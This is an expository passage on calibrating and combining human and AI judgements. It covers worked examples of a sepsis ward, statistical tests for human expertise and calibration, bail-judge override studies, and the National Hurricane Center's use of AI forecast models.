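The 30% and 70% must come from patients with the same score. Across the whole ward, the nurse would look more accurate, because many patients are plainly well and the model also gives them low scores. Suppose the nurse was unconcerned about 10% of all sepsis cases and 90% of all other patients. Putting those rates into the formula would give 7%, which is too low because it counts the evidence shared by the nurse and the model twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the more an AI system's information overlaps with a person's own, the less that person gains from it, even if they combine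 the two views perfectly.

Small numbers limit what the ward can learn. With 11 cases among 50 patients, the 95% range for the true rate is 13% to 35%, which excludes both the model's 40% and the ward's 2%. With 2 cases among 10 patients, the range would be 6% to 51%, which no longer excludes the model's 40%. Because high scores are rare, the ward may have to pool its records with those of other wards or include scores from 0.30 to 0.50, but either would mix patients whose risks may differ.

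### Why the ward has to count

It might seem easier to average the two opinions, or to follow whichever party is more confident. An invented example shows how both can fail. A nurse and a model each give 200 patients a probability of 0.8 or 0.3, and each predicts the event when the probability is above 0.5:

| Model | Nurse | Patients | Had the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 |
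| 0.3 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 80 | 30 |

The operator and the model are both calibrated, and each is right for 150 patients. In the 40 cases where they disagree, their probabilities average 0.55, and the more confident one gives 0.8. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident party therefore both predict the event in all 40 cases. The event never occurs in those cases, so each rule is right for only 130 patients. Someone who had counted the outcomes of past disagreements would predict no event in those cases and be right for 170.

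*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer can be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, so averaging may still work well in many hospitals. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the two parties' errors are negatively correlated, but a hospital would need records of both parties' predictions and the outcomes to know whether this holds.

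In the same example, when the nurse says 0.3 and the model's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the actual rate falls from 38% to 0. A higher score should therefore reassure the nurse, which few people would guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that with some calibrated models, nobody who treats a higher probability as a stronger reason to act can make the best decisions. Calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence is enough to fix this. On the ward, the software would show 22% or 60% after the nurse had entered a view.

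The gain from doing so may be small. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) adjusted an AI's stated confidence this way in a colour-guessing game. The best result players could have achieved differed only minimally between the groups.

### When the nurse's information changes the decision

The alert fires at 5% risk, so a patient at 22% needs a check just as much as one at 40%. The nurse's view matters for a treatment worth starting only above 30%. At that threshold, a false alarm counts 3/7 as much as a true case. Treating all 93 patients, with 37 true cases and 56 false alarms, is worth 37 − 56 × 3/7 = 13 true cases. Treating only the 43 who worried the nurse, with 26 true cases and 17 false alarms, is worth 26 − 17 × 3/7, or about 18.7.

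*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measured this effect with five radiologists, a model and 500 chest X-rays. For the 10% of cases in which a radiologist and the model disagreed most, it estimated how often the radiologist's reading would leave the best action unchanged. The estimate was 11% with an action threshold of one half and 97% with a threshold of five sixths, although the radiologists' knowledge was the same in both. A hospital with few reviewers should therefore send them cases where a second opinion could move the probability across the threshold, which are not always the cases with the widest disagreement.

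### Testing whether human judgement adds information

The nurse's advantage could come from something outside the record, such as the patient's colour, or from reading the record better than the model does. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for information from outside the record:

1. Pair patients whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
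2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human judgements.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of errors people really made. If the real number is lower than almost all the others, people knew something that the inputs do not contain.

The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whom to admit, and a standard risk score based on nine inputs was available for comparison. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need admission, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients and would have included 98% of those who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. Based on these figures, a hospital might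 have let the score decide whom to admit.

The test gave evidence that the doctors used information beyond the score's nine inputs. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs, only 23 had both different decisions and different outcomes, so swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors only in those pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 21 of the 23. If they had been guessing within pairs, the chance of a result at least that good would have been about 1 in 30,000. Doctors can ask about blood thinners, for instance, which the score ignores. No model restricted to the nine inputs could capture everything the doctors knew, but a model with more inputs might.

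The ward can run a simpler version by pairing patients with the same score instead of the same inputs. This tests whether the nurse adds anything to this model, regardless of where that contribution comes from. In the ward's table, a gap as wide as the one between 22% and 60% would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

People can also add information in some cases but not others. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight models at recognising a partly or fully collapsed lung. Across all 500 X-rays, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, so they could not tell those patients apart. In that group, the radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy patients, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those with the condition. The reference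 answer was a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured the human readers. Even so, the result suggests asking for a human second opinion when several good models give the same answer for every patient in a group.

### College advisors and their software

The test is harder to interpret when people act on a case instead of predicting its outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to a trial at Georgia State University that randomly assigned 1,037 students to standard advising or to an intensive programme in which software flagged students at risk. The programme raised average grades after four years and the graduation rate after six, but those results could not show how much the advisors had contributed beyond the software.

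Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with students in the programme and recorded which of 20 actions they took, such as recommending a timetable. Removing incomplete records left 424 students and 3,507 meetings. The researchers paired students in the same term who had similar data at enrolment, and swapped the advisors' actions within each pair.

Five types of action predicted students' results in ways that the enrolment data did not explain. Four predicted whether a student's grades that term were high, and one predicted whether the student returned the next term. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67% of actions potentially drew on expertise that the software lacked.

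That figure is better read as an upper limit for these five kinds of action. Recommending a timetable predicted that a student would return, but students who ask for next term's timetable usually plan to come back anyway. Three actions predicted worse grades, probably because advisors used them with students in trouble. In the advisors' notes, low engagement was by far the most common reason for asking a student to make an appointment. The software's risk scores were also unavailable, so the comparison used only data from enrolment. A system with access to last term's grades might have matched some of the advisors' apparent insight.

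The researchers prove that such records alone cannot establish that an action was both well aimed and effective, so they also read the notes. The notes contain convincing individual examples, such as an advisor who arranged nearby classrooms for a student who could not walk far.

The ward's table has a similar weakness, because a nurse's concern, like an alert, can change the outcome. Among the 43 patients who caused concern, early treatment may prevent some cases and make the gap between the groups look too narrow, while extra tests and antibiotics may add recorded cases and make it look too wide. To judge the size of either effect, the ward would need records of what staff did after the nurse became concerned.

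### Calibration within groups

The patients who scored 0.40 can be grouped by age, illness or recent surgery as well as by the nurse's view, and each patient belongs to several groups at once. *Multicalibration* means calibration within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent unfair predictions for people within disadvantaged groups. For example, a lender's model could give every member of a group that group's average chance of repaying. It would be calibrated for the group but unfair to the members most likely to repay.

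Their algorithm looks for a group and a score at which predictions and outcomes differ by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions and searches again, because correcting one group can make the predictions for another less accurate. Each correction lowers the overall squared error, so the process has to end. On the ward, replacing 0.40 with 0.22 for patients the nurse was not worried about and 0.60 for those she was would lower the Brier score for these 93 patients from 0.240 to 0.203.

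The list cannot include every possible group. For example, a model calibrated within the group "patients who will develop sepsis" would have to give every member a probability of 1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the list to groups that someone could identify from the data before the outcome. The groups also have to be large enough. In the researchers' simplest bound, which they later improve, doubling the number of groups hardly changes how many patients the method needs, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies that number by 64.

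Ranges have the same problem as probabilities. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that ranges with 95% coverage on average could be wrong for every patient under 25. This could happen if they made up 4% of patients and the ranges covered 99% of everyone else. A hospital can avoid this by running the conformal calculation separately for each age group. Each group needs at least 9 calibration cases to produce a finite 90% range, and many more to produce a stable one.

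A patient would prefer a guarantee for their own case, but that is impossible without further assumptions when the inputs include continuous measurements. No earlier patient has exactly the same record, so we can't rule out from the data that outcomes are quite different for this combination of values. A method that guaranteed coverage for every individual, whatever the pattern in the data, would have to give ranges of infinite average width.

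Barber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee barely helps. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in *every* group that contains at least a tenth of its patients, including groups nobody has thought of. It can do little better than use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, which would miss at most 5% of such a group even if all the misses fell in it. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports similar limits for estimates of the average outcome given the inputs. For a yes-or-no event such as sepsis, that average is the event's probability.

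A hospital can get a stronger guarantee by assuming that patients with similar records have similar risks. This is often reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Alternatively, the hospital can name a limited set of groups in advance, and an obvious choice is to group patients by whether the nurse was worried.

### Testing for too many rare events

Nurses are also surprised in the opposite case, when a patient who worries them has a low score. Suppose the hospital records 1,000 such patients, each with a score of 0.02, and 35 of them develop sepsis. If the model were right about these patients, the expected number would be about 20.

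The hospital can test this as the outcomes arrive by imagining a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each patient in turn. The odds are fair if the true rate is 2%, but the gambler bets as if it were 4%. Each case of sepsis then multiplies the stake by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each patient without sepsis multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. After all 1,000 patients, the stake is:

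2³⁵ × (0.96 / 0.98)⁹⁶⁵ ≈ 78

If only 20 patients had developed sepsis, the gambler would have been left with 0.002. Statisticians call this final amount an *e-value*, and a large one is evidence against the model's probability. The usual threshold is 20, so an e-value of 78 is strong evidence that 2% is too low for patients who worry the nurse.

The limit comes from the fairness of the bets. If the true rate is 2%, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average:

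0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1

Suppose the gambler plans to stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. The average final stake still can't exceed 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however long the gambler plays, so the hospital can check the stake after every patient and stop whenever it likes, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, explain that ordinary significance tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance. Checking ten times at evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. An e-value allows repeated checks but gives weaker evidence from the same data. Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a cautious p-value of 0.013, while an ordinary test planned for exactly 1,000 patients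 would give about 0.001.

The gambler also has to choose each bet before seeing the outcome. Betting on 3.5% would have multiplied the stake about 110 times, but nobody could have known to choose that rate before the patients' results were in. A bet on 4% can't detect too few events, so the hospital needs a separate bet for that. For the 50 patients at 0.40 who did not worry the nurse, betting on 20% would have multiplied the stake about 36 times.

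Forecasts that look several steps ahead need a higher limit. By the formula in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a daily forecast for three days ahead would need an e-value of about 60 instead of 20. Plotting the e-value over time can show when the trouble began, though not what is wrong with the forecasts. If the e-value started to climb in the month when the laboratory changed its equipment, the hospital could check that change first.

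### Choosing cases because they surprised someone

All these checks depend on how the hospital selects its cases. It can legitimately select patients whose scores surprised the nurse, because that happens before anyone knows the outcome, but selecting patients whose outcomes surprised someone makes any model look bad. For example, if 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 2%, about 20 will develop sepsis. If the hospital reviews only those 20, a model that correctly gave each of them a probability of 0.02 will seem to have underestimated their risk.

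Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the mistake with rain forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives each day an 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, matching the forecast. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's, though they were just as sunny. She is right, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

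Memory can introduce the same error even when the surprise came first. Of the 50 patients who did not worry the nurse, 39 stayed well and 11 developed sepsis. Suppose the hospital relied on nurses to report disagreements afterwards, and they remembered 30 of the patients who stayed well but only 3 of those who became ill. The risk calculated from these reports would be 9% instead of 22%, which would encourage nurses to dismiss scores they should act on. Nurses therefore need to record their view of every patient before the score appears.

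Searching many groups is another way to select on the outcome. If the hospital tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level and the model is sound in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The hospital can avoid this by dividing a single stake equally among the groups and raising an alarm only when the total reaches 20. To trigger the alarm alone, a group would have to grow its share 400-fold. If the hospital notices a pattern in old records, such as scores that run too high after surgery, it should start a new stake with the next surgical patient and leave out the old cases.

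## Who has been right in practice: judges and hurricane forecasters

A ward that began recording its nurses' views today would need months to collect enough outcomes to judge them, but courts and weather services already have such records. In the most detailed study of bail overrides, most judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Hurricane forecasters have roughly matched the best AI model on storm strength but have fallen behind it on storm tracks. Forecasters are also much easier to check than judges, because a forecast doesn't change what the storm does, whereas jailing a defendant prevents anyone from seeing whether the defendant would have missed a court date.

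### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A US judge who sets bail influences whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such scores. Six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and very few validation studies checked calibration.

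To judge an override, a researcher needs to know what the defendant did after release, but a jailed defendant was never released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 similar defendants to each of two judges (the figures are invented):

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 90 |
| Missed court | 12 | 27 |
| Rate among those released | 20% | 30% |

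If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release and 30 more, those 30 account for the 15 extra missed court dates, a rate of 50%. A researcher with only the strict judge's records might have assumed a rate of 20% for them, which would make the strict judge look needlessly harsh. Neither judge released the last 10 defendants, so the rate for all 100 could be from 27% to 37%.

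A decision can also serve aims other than prediction. A judge may give a low-risk offender a long sentence because the crime was serious, which isn't a forecasting error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem.

Studies deal with these problems in different ways. In their study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. This assumption ignores whatever else the judge knew. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) chose bail decisions in a place where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which reduces the omitted payoff problem. They used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, as in the example, and tried several assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

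### Which judges beat the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

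In the simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, probably because it applied their usual policy without the variation from one case to the next.

These results come from a simulation in which an algorithm replaced judges. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where judges made those mistakes was an improvement. Whether it should decide every case depended on how harmful one considers jailing someone unnecessarily.

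Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' overrides in a court where the judges saw an algorithm's recommendations. Their 2023 working paper reported that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

To find out what the better judges knew, the researchers searched case reports for details that the algorithm did not use. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. When the researchers added the new details to a model of the judges' decisions, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions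 less accurately. Both groups could see facts that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges seem to have used the relevant ones consistently. The better group was about six of the 62 judges in the sample, so this explanation of their success is only suggestive.

Algorithms don't always make better decisions than judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on nine factors. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, yet their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive it. The score's own recommendations produced more false alarms than unaided judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues had compared judges with a far more elaborate machine-learning model, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but there is no general answer to whether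 judges outperform algorithms.

Overrides can also introduce bias. In Virginia, judges gave Black offenders longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied. Their leniency also depended on offenders' age, marital status and employment, which might reflect real information about risk, a view of what is fair, or both. Following the algorithm in every case would have shortened sentences and slightly increased reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the state legislature had wanted.

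### Managers who hired against the test

A study of hiring supports the same conclusion as the bail overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer.

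A firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, so the researchers compared managers instead of individual choices. Given similar applicants, managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available had workers who left sooner. If those managers had mostly spotted talent that the test missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

A manager may want someone who not only stays but also, for example, gets on with the team. And the comparison is of averages, so a few managers could still have good judgement, like the six or so judges.

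### Melissa: 40 forecasts out of 50

Forecasts don't change what a hurricane does, so they can be checked against what happened. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours, and the forecaster on duty signs a public discussion of the reasons for it. These discussions record forecasters' disagreements with the models as they happened.

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm near Jamaica with winds of 60 knots. About 40 of the 50 forecasts in Google DeepMind's AI ensemble showed it reaching Category 5, the top of the scale, which begins at 137 knots (about 250 km/h). In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), forecaster Philippe Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" and forecast a peak of 135 knots. Official forecasts use steps of 5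 knots, so this was one step short of Category 5.

The track mattered because land weakens a hurricane. The AI models predicted that Melissa would keep moving west or southwest over very warm water, while the main physics-based models predicted that it would drift towards Jamaica.

By late afternoon the storm had strengthened to 80 knots and the predicted tracks had moved closer together. HAFS-A, a physics-based hurricane model, now also predicted Category 5. Papin raised the forecast peak to 140 knots in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025). Six hours later, a different forecaster kept that figure in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025), citing the regional physics models. The fourth row below comes from *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025).

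| Local time | Winds at the time | DeepMind forecasts reaching Category 5 | Official peak forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October, 11 am | 60 knots | About 40 of 50 | 135 knots |
| 25 October, 5 pm | 80 knots | About 40 of 50 | 140 knots |
| 25 October, 11 pm | 100 knots | Not stated | 140 knots |
| 26 October, 5 pm | 125 knots | 48 of 50 | 140 knots |

Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for an Atlantic landfall. NOAA's preliminary figure for deaths in Jamaica is 45. The ensemble had correctly forecast the storm's category, and even the raised official forecast was too low.

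Papin still had reason not to accept the 40 out of 50 at once. The share was a raw count from a model in its first season, and nobody had enough past cases to say whether 80% of its forecasts meant an 80% chance. His caution also did little harm. In the morning he mentioned Category 5 as a possibility and lowered the peak by only one step. In the afternoon he stressed that a Category 4 landfall would have almost the same effects as a Category 5 landfall.

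Another AI ensemble would have misled him badly if he had relied on it alone. Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that all 51 forecasts in the European weather centre's AI ensemble missed the intensification, although some runs of the centre's physics-based ensemble captured it.

*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official forecasts of Hurricane Melissa's strength were better than every model's at nearly every lead time. They gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The National Hurricane Center had never before predicted Category 5 for a storm that was still Category 1. Its staff partly credit AI ensembles, along with better regional models, for giving forecasters the confidence to issue such aggressive forecasts. The useful comparison here was between the model alone and a forecaster who had checked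 its output against aircraft data and other models.

### Isaias: Florida or farther west

A year later, physics-based models favoured Louisiana or Mississippi for Hurricane Isaias's landfall on the US Gulf coast, while AI models favoured Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that on the morning of 7 October 2026, the NHC moved its forecast track east but kept it west of the DeepMind average and of HCCA, a blend that weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases.

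The split remained the next morning. Papin, again on duty, leaned towards DeepMind and HCCA in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) because they had been the best track guidance that year. His forecast positions on either side of the coast were both at 87.6° west, which implied a landfall in Alabama. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October, roughly 100 km farther east. The hurricane warning, which ran from Mississippi well into the Panhandle, already covered Destin.

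*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab. DeepMind's models came closest to the landfall site and, three days ahead, were within a few hours of the right time. The European and American AI ensembles came next. The two physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least a day too late. HurriLab's founder had led the hurricane centre's adoption of AI models, so he had some stake in their success, but the ranking fits the official landfall position.

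DeepMind did less well on the storm's strength. Michael Brennan, the centre's director, said the centre's blended forecast beat DeepMind's on that measure (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). A forecaster who had followed DeepMind on everything would have predicted the track better but the winds worse.

The centre hedged by moving its forecast track only part of the way east. A track between two groups of models limits the error if either group is wrong, but it sacrifices accuracy if one group is usually right. Whether the centre hedged too much depends on how the models had performed over many storms.

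### Scores over whole seasons

The hurricane centre measures *skill* as the percentage by which a forecast's average error falls below that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the paths of past storms. In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts for two days ahead missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles (99 km) and had a skill of 72%. The baseline must therefore have missed by an average of about 191 nautical miles.

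Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps avoid blaming forecasters for a hard year. In 2025, errors in official forecasts of Atlantic storm strength were higher than the average of the previous five years, by 40–50% at the longer ranges. But the baseline's errors rose by up to 90% because so many storms strengthened suddenly, and the official forecasts' skill stayed near its record high.

The 2025 rows below come from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives the 2026 results, which a former branch chief at the centre compiled.

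| Season | Track | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about level |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours | Official forecast among the best at every range |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, to 6 September | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | About level, with HCCA ahead of both |

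The comparisons with DeepMind for 2025 use the same forecast times for every model, but they leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which came before DeepMind's model was available. The Atlantic season had only 13 storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so its 240 official forecasts are much weaker evidence than 240 independent cases would be.

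The official forecasts are also not independent of DeepMind's, because forecasters could usually see its output before they issued their own. Copying it would have produced a tie, so at the ranges where DeepMind led on tracks, forecasters' departures from it made the official forecast slightly worse on average. For sudden strengthening in Atlantic storms in 2025, however, the centre's preview shows that official forecasts caught more episodes than any model available at the time, and did better on a score that also counts false alarms.

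Some of the lost accuracy on tracks was deliberate. Model tracks can shift back and forth between runs, and Lowry says the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy by changing the official track gradually, so that people planning an evacuation aren't sent one way and then the other. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones, but their average track error was substantially lower. Scoring the forecasters only on track error would count their steadiness as a mistake. This is the same omitted payoff problem as scoring judges only on reoffending, which ignores their other aims.

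The strength results also show that "AI" is too broad a category to trust or distrust. The European AI model was about as good as DeepMind's on tracks in 2025 but did worse than the simple baseline on strength. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the single forecast, so Lowry advised readers to stay wary of the ensemble's weak winds for the rest of the season.

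### How forecasters learned what weight to give it

The National Hurricane Center adopted DeepMind's model after extended evaluation, not because of one impressive storm. Wallace Hogsett, then its science officer, described the process in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). The staff spent 2024 and 2025 evaluating AI models, and tested them with partners before using any for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience with the AI models, they began to use them alongside the existing ones. By August 2026 this was routine, and the centre placed its track for Iselle, a weakening Pacific storm, between HCCA and the DeepMind average.

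Quick outcomes made such a short trial possible. Forecasters can check a five-day forecast after five days, and it doesn't alter the storm. A bail judge may wait months for an outcome and never sees one for people who stay in jail. The ward falls in between, because its outcomes arrive within 24 hours but treatment can change them.

Published scores also helped, even when they contradicted the centre's view of its own forecasts. Hogsett said the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. Weeks later, the verification report showed DeepMind's model slightly ahead of the official forecast on Atlantic tracks up to three days out, and further ahead in the eastern Pacific. Courts rarely have comparable scores, and without them a judge whose overrides are no better than random is unlikely to find out.

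Forecasters could also compare models that work differently. Physics-based models solve equations for the atmosphere, while AI models apply patterns learned from past weather. Hogsett pointed out that the two types therefore tend to make different errors. This is why HAFS-A's forecast of a Category 5 Melissa was stronger evidence than another ten DeepMind runs would have been. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026) describes work to include DeepMind's forecasts in HCCA and the simpler blends. That should make the blends more accurate, but it may also make comparing them with DeepMind less informative, because they will partly depend on DeepMind's forecasts.

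They did all this without an explanation of the model's output. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists are uncomfortable not knowing why the model is right. Hogsett said that researchers were studying the question. In the meantime, forecasters looked for supporting evidence in the storm itself. Papin's afternoon forecast for Melissa cited an eye taking shape on radar and few obstacles to further strengthening. Those observations gave him separate grounds for believing DeepMind's model, although they could not show how it had reached its answer.

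## How unexpected outputs and explanations change what operators do

Most operators lack the seasons of published scores that helped hurricane forecasters decide how much weight to give an AI model. A nurse who sees an output of 0.40 for a patient who looks well has to respond within minutes, and the response may depend as much on how the number is presented as on whether it is right. Psychologists have studied this mainly by giving people advice they knew to be right or wrong. People often notice a large error but tend to correct only part of it, and in several experiments they corrected less when given an explanation.

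### Two opposite errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other information contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it far more often than students who had no aid. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the aid even though their gauges contradicted it.

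*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than the human alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015. In one of their experiments, people forecast how well business students would do and could tie a cash bonus to either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it had outperformed people.

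The same nurse can make both errors in one shift. Feeling reassured by a score of 0.01 when the patient is shivering would be automation bias. Dismissing the score of 0.40 because most earlier alerts were false might be algorithm aversion. But when six alerts in seven are false, some discounting is justified, and it is an error only if the nurse discounts the score more than its record warrants.

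### Why agreement is a poor measure

A hospital might measure reliance by how often nurses' final decisions agree with the model. Suppose two nurses each assess the same 100 patients, decide whether to call a doctor, see the model's recommendation, and decide again. Each nurse's first decision is right for 70 patients, and the model's recommendation is right for 80.

| First judgement and recommendation | Patients | Nurse A ends up with the model | Nurse B ends up with the model |
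|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Nurse wrong, model right | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Nurse right, model wrong | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Final agreement** | **100** | **87** | **87** |
| **Final decisions that are right** | | **83** | **73** |

Both nurses agree with the model 87 times and change their minds 17 times, but nurse A makes ten more correct decisions. Two newer measures distinguish the nurses. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice switches to the right answer. Nurse A does this in 15 of 20 cases, or 75%, and nurse B in 50%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts with the right answer and receives wrong advice keeps their answer. Nurse A does this in 8 of 10 cases, or 80%, and nurse B in 30%.

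For these patients, the number of correct final decisions is:

60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

A nurse who always followed the model would score 100% and 0%, and would be right about 80 patients. Nurse B does better than she would alone but worse than if she had always followed it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used these newer measures, and ten used an older approach that counts how often people's final answers match wrong advice. By the older count, nurse A over-relied on 12 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations, although she had reached the same wrong answer by herself in ten of those cases. Trust questionnaires can't replace measures of reliance, because people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

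The newer measures need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. They also need a right answer to compare against. One patient's outcome can't show whether a probability of 0.40 was right, so on a ward these measures are meaningful only over many patients.

### Wrong scores for job applicants

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues measured people's surprise directly. They recruited 218 people online, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters. Each participant read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw what looked like an algorithm's estimate of each applicant's suitability, and then gave a rating from 0% to 100%.

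The researchers had set the scores themselves. Six graduate students in organisational psychology had first judged the applicants' true suitability, which ranged from 50% to 70%. Three of the scores matched these judgements and the other three were 40 points too low, so an applicant judged 60% suitable was given a score of 20%.

Participants' ratings differed from the wrong scores by an average of 26.9 points and from the right ones by 14.7, so they had evidently noticed that something was wrong. But fully correcting a wrong score meant raising it by 40 points, and the average rating for these applicants must still have been at least 13 points too low. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the displayed score, starting from it and adjusting too little. Departing from the right scores also did harm, because those scores were the best available estimates.

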